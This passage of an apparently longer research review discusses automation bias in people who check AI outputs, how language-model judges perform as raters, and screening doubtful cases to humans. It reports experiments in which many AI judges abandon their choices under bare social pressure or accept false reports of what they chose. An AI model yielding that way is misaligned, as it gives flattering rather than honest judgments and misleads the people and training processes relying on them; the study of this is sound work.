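Many people would be more accurate if they deferred to AI more. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that the predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found the same tendency in a fact-checking experiment and traced it mostly to people's overconfidence in what they had found out themselves.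 But people who give the AI's answer too little weight can still relax their own checking. Participants in the fact-checking experiment spent about 40 per cent less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was completely unsure.

### The same grade from a person or an AI

In most of these trials, the machine gave people information as well as a recommendation. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, isolated the effect of knowing that a recommendation came from a machine. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a list of which answers were right and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. A label attributed the mark to either a colleague or an AI system. Some teachers saw work that deserved 8, so the proposed mark was harsh, and others saw work that deserved 2, so it was lenient. Each teacher then gave their own mark.

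Teachers corrected a harsh mark less when they thought an AI had given it. Their own marks then differed from the fair mark by an average of 1.59 points, compared with 1.39 when they thought a colleague had given it. After adjusting for differences between teachers and regions, the researchers estimated the gap at 0.30 points, or 22 per cent. For lenient marks, the supposed source made no clear difference.

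The experiment therefore supports automation bias only for harsh marks, and the effect is small on a ten-point scale. A general tendency to defer to machines should have appeared with lenient marks too. Goulas and colleagues suggest that a harsh AI seems competent, but this explanation is shaky because their reported findings conflict. They report that teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague whether the mark was harsh or lenient, but also that the AI label raised the grader's perceived ability when the mark was harsh.

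Each teacher corrected one mark, so their deference cannot have come from a habit formed by repetition during the experiment. The same is largely true of Jain's raters, who judged about 36 sentences each.

Deferring to an AI can affect people's judgements even after its help is withdrawn. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people sorted images by their share of dark and light cells, with help from an AI that consistently misclassified one kind of image. They made errors on the same kind, which unaided people found easy, and continued to do so without the AI. This looks like habit, but they may have learned a false rule from the AI and applied it deliberately. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that a warning reduced how much of the bias people took on, which fits a mistaken belief better than a habit. Even among those who weren't warned, 82 per cent said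 afterwards that they had noticed errors in the AI's advice.

Employers also cannot rely on outsiders to demand careful review. In two experiments, described in an abstract posted by HKU Law (2026), 7,651 people assessed sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. They considered an algorithm's decisions less fair than a human's, but the difference disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even minimally.

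### Replacing raters with AI judges

An AI judge doesn't get tired, and its three-hundredth judgment needn't differ from its third. If repetition makes human raters exploitable, an AI judge avoids that problem, but it may still respond to cues that have nothing to do with quality.

Wu, whose human participants missed most swapped answers, ran a similar test on fifteen language models. Each model chose the better answer in 200 pairs and gave its reasons. The experimenter then thanked it for choosing the other answer and asked it to explain. Nine models almost always objected, accepting the false report at most 1.5 per cent of the time. The other six accepted it 4 to 33 per cent of the time.

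Some models seem to have relied on their own written reasons to catch the mistake. When Wu had them first give a choice without reasons, four models accepted false reports significantly more often. The rate for DeepSeek-R1 rose from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent.

Social pressure had a much larger effect. The experimenter correctly reported the model's choice, then said the other answer was much better and asked the model to reconsider. Across thirteen models (Wu left out two because of a coding error), the median rate of giving in was 91.4 per cent. Many of the pairs were close, so some changes of mind could be reasonable, but the experimenter gave no argument for the other answer.

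In ordinary training nobody argues with an AI judge after it chooses, so that figure doesn't measure how often the judge would produce wrong labels. The models are also older than today's best. Still, Wu's result shows that a judge can recall its choice perfectly and abandon it for no good reason. If a judge that yields to confident assertion replaced a rater who favours headings, the labelling would still have a predictable weakness, though a different one.

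A single AI judge can also spread its weakness across more of the labels. In an earlier example, a bias affected a fifth of the labels and moved the average preference from 50 to 53 per cent. If one AI judge with the same bias supplied every label, the average would be 65 per cent. With a penalty strength λ of 0.5, policy training would multiply the favoured answer's odds by 3.4 instead of 1.3.

Adding a second AI judge may not help much. In Shi and colleagues' data, Sonnet's errors correlated with Gemini's at 0.60, while a model's errors correlated with people's at 0.41. So adding human judgments to a model's answers provides more new information than adding a second model's, even though people are no more accurate overall.

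An important practical advantage of AI judges is that their biases are quicker to find. A developer can run a judge on thousands of pairs of responses that differ only in length, measure its length bias and change its instructions the same day. Finding the same bias in four human raters would take weeks.

### Passing on the doubtful cases

Screening uses the machine's judgment where it is confident and a person's elsewhere. Jain and colleagues ran their fact-checker 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences and took the share of runs that agreed with the majority as its confidence. People judged the 280 sentences on which this share was 62 per cent or lower. Screening improves on the AI alone by

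share passed on × (people's accuracy on those cases − AI's accuracy on them)

or 0.146 × (71.3 − 60.5) ≈ 1.6 percentage points. This raised accuracy from 87.7 to 89.3 per cent, though the researchers chose the cut-off using the same sentences they tested it on, which may flatter the result. When raters also saw the fact-checker's evidence, accuracy reached 91.3 per cent. Some of that further gain may come from practice, because many of those raters had taken part before.

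| Trial | People alone | AI alone | People with AI help on every item | Screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 75.1% | 87.7% | Below AI alone | 89.3%, or 91.3% with evidence shown |
| Agarwal and colleagues, fact-checking | 68.9% | 73.3% | 72.3% | 74.9% |
| Shi and colleagues, three suggested answers | 62.5% | 65.3% | 61.7% | No consistent gain |
| Shi and colleagues, question split into parts | 62.5% | 63.4% | 64.5% | No consistent gain |

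In both fact-checking experiments, screening did better than showing people the AI's opinion on every item. It failed in Shi's broader set of tasks, where even the best rule for each setting averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. A perfect rule for choosing between Sonnet and unaided people would have reached 78 per cent. People could have corrected many of the AI's errors, but the AI's confidence was a poor guide to where those errors were.

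Confident mistakes are the main weakness of screening. From Jain's figures, the fact-checker misjudged about 236 sentences, and only about 111 of those were among the 280 that people saw. More than half of its errors never reached a person, so even careful raters could not have corrected them.

### When the remaining cases keep people thinking

Screening should weaken raters' habit of agreeing with the machine if the cases passed on to them call for different answers. Jain's fact-checker was right about 88 per cent of all sentences but only about 60 per cent of the doubtful ones. A perfectly accurate rater who saw its verdicts would therefore agree with it 88 times in 100 when checking every sentence, but 60 times in 100 when checking only the doubtful ones.

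On the value-free account of habit, the habit of agreeing would settle at a strength near those shares. Under Wagner and colleagues' simple rule, with repetition weighted as before, a rater whose own evidence was evenly balanced would then side with the machine 68 per cent of the time without screening and 55 per cent with it. The rule comes from work on key presses, so these figures illustrate only the direction of the effect.

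For approval prompts, the mix of cases matters more than their number. Anthropic's automated check, which blocked 89 per cent of planted dangerous commands, could spare users most of their clicks. But if 97 of every 100 prompts that still reach a user deserve an "allow", she will still click "allow" almost every time, and she will have less practice in reading commands.

Screening can also make bad items more common among those a rater sees. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 items are bad, and the screen sends her 100 items, 20 of them bad. In the earlier signal-detection example, a rater with a d′ of 2 who judged all 1,000 caught 7 bad items. With one item in five bad, the same rule lowers her threshold, and she catches about 12 of the 20. However, the doubtful cases that a screen sends her are often harder to judge. If her d′ falls to 1, she catches only 4, and she needs a d′ of about 1.3 to do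 as well as before. She has ten times as long for each item, which might make up the difference.

Raters who judge fewer cases could also become less skilled. Jain's unaided raters improved from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent between the first and last rounds, which counts against the idea that practice worsens judgment, although weaker raters may have dropped out. With screening at Jain's cut-off, a rater who used to judge 50 sentences a day would judge about seven. An employer could keep raters in practice by giving a smaller team more cases each, but a full day of only hard cases may be more tiring.

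Help that suits beginners may not suit them once they have more experience. In the last round, showing raters evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and showing them the full output, with verdict and confidence, made them significantly less accurate than having no help. A simple explanation is that skilled raters lose more accuracy when they defer to a machine that is often wrong.

It therefore seems best to pass doubtful cases to raters without the machine's verdict, so that they have nothing to defer to. Withholding the verdict made little difference to accuracy in Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, where screening was 74.9 per cent accurate when people saw the AI's assessment of the cases they received and 74.7 per cent when they didn't. Evidence can still help raters while they are learning.

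She should also get some of the cases the machine was confident about, chosen at random and not marked as such. In Jain's experiment, a 5 per cent sample of those cases would add 82 sentences, about six of which the machine had misjudged. That is enough to reveal a serious fault in the screen, and the sample would keep her familiar with ordinary items. It would also add variety if the machine's doubts were mostly about one kind of claim, such as dates, since checking only those could become as monotonous as the work it replaced.

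None of these trials tested whether deference becomes a habit. Researchers could find out by adapting the new-guideline test. They would show accurate AI verdicts to one group of raters for 2,000 items and to another for 50, then tell both groups that a much worse model now writes the verdicts. If deference had become a habit, the raters who saw 2,000 items would find it harder to stop agreeing with the verdicts.
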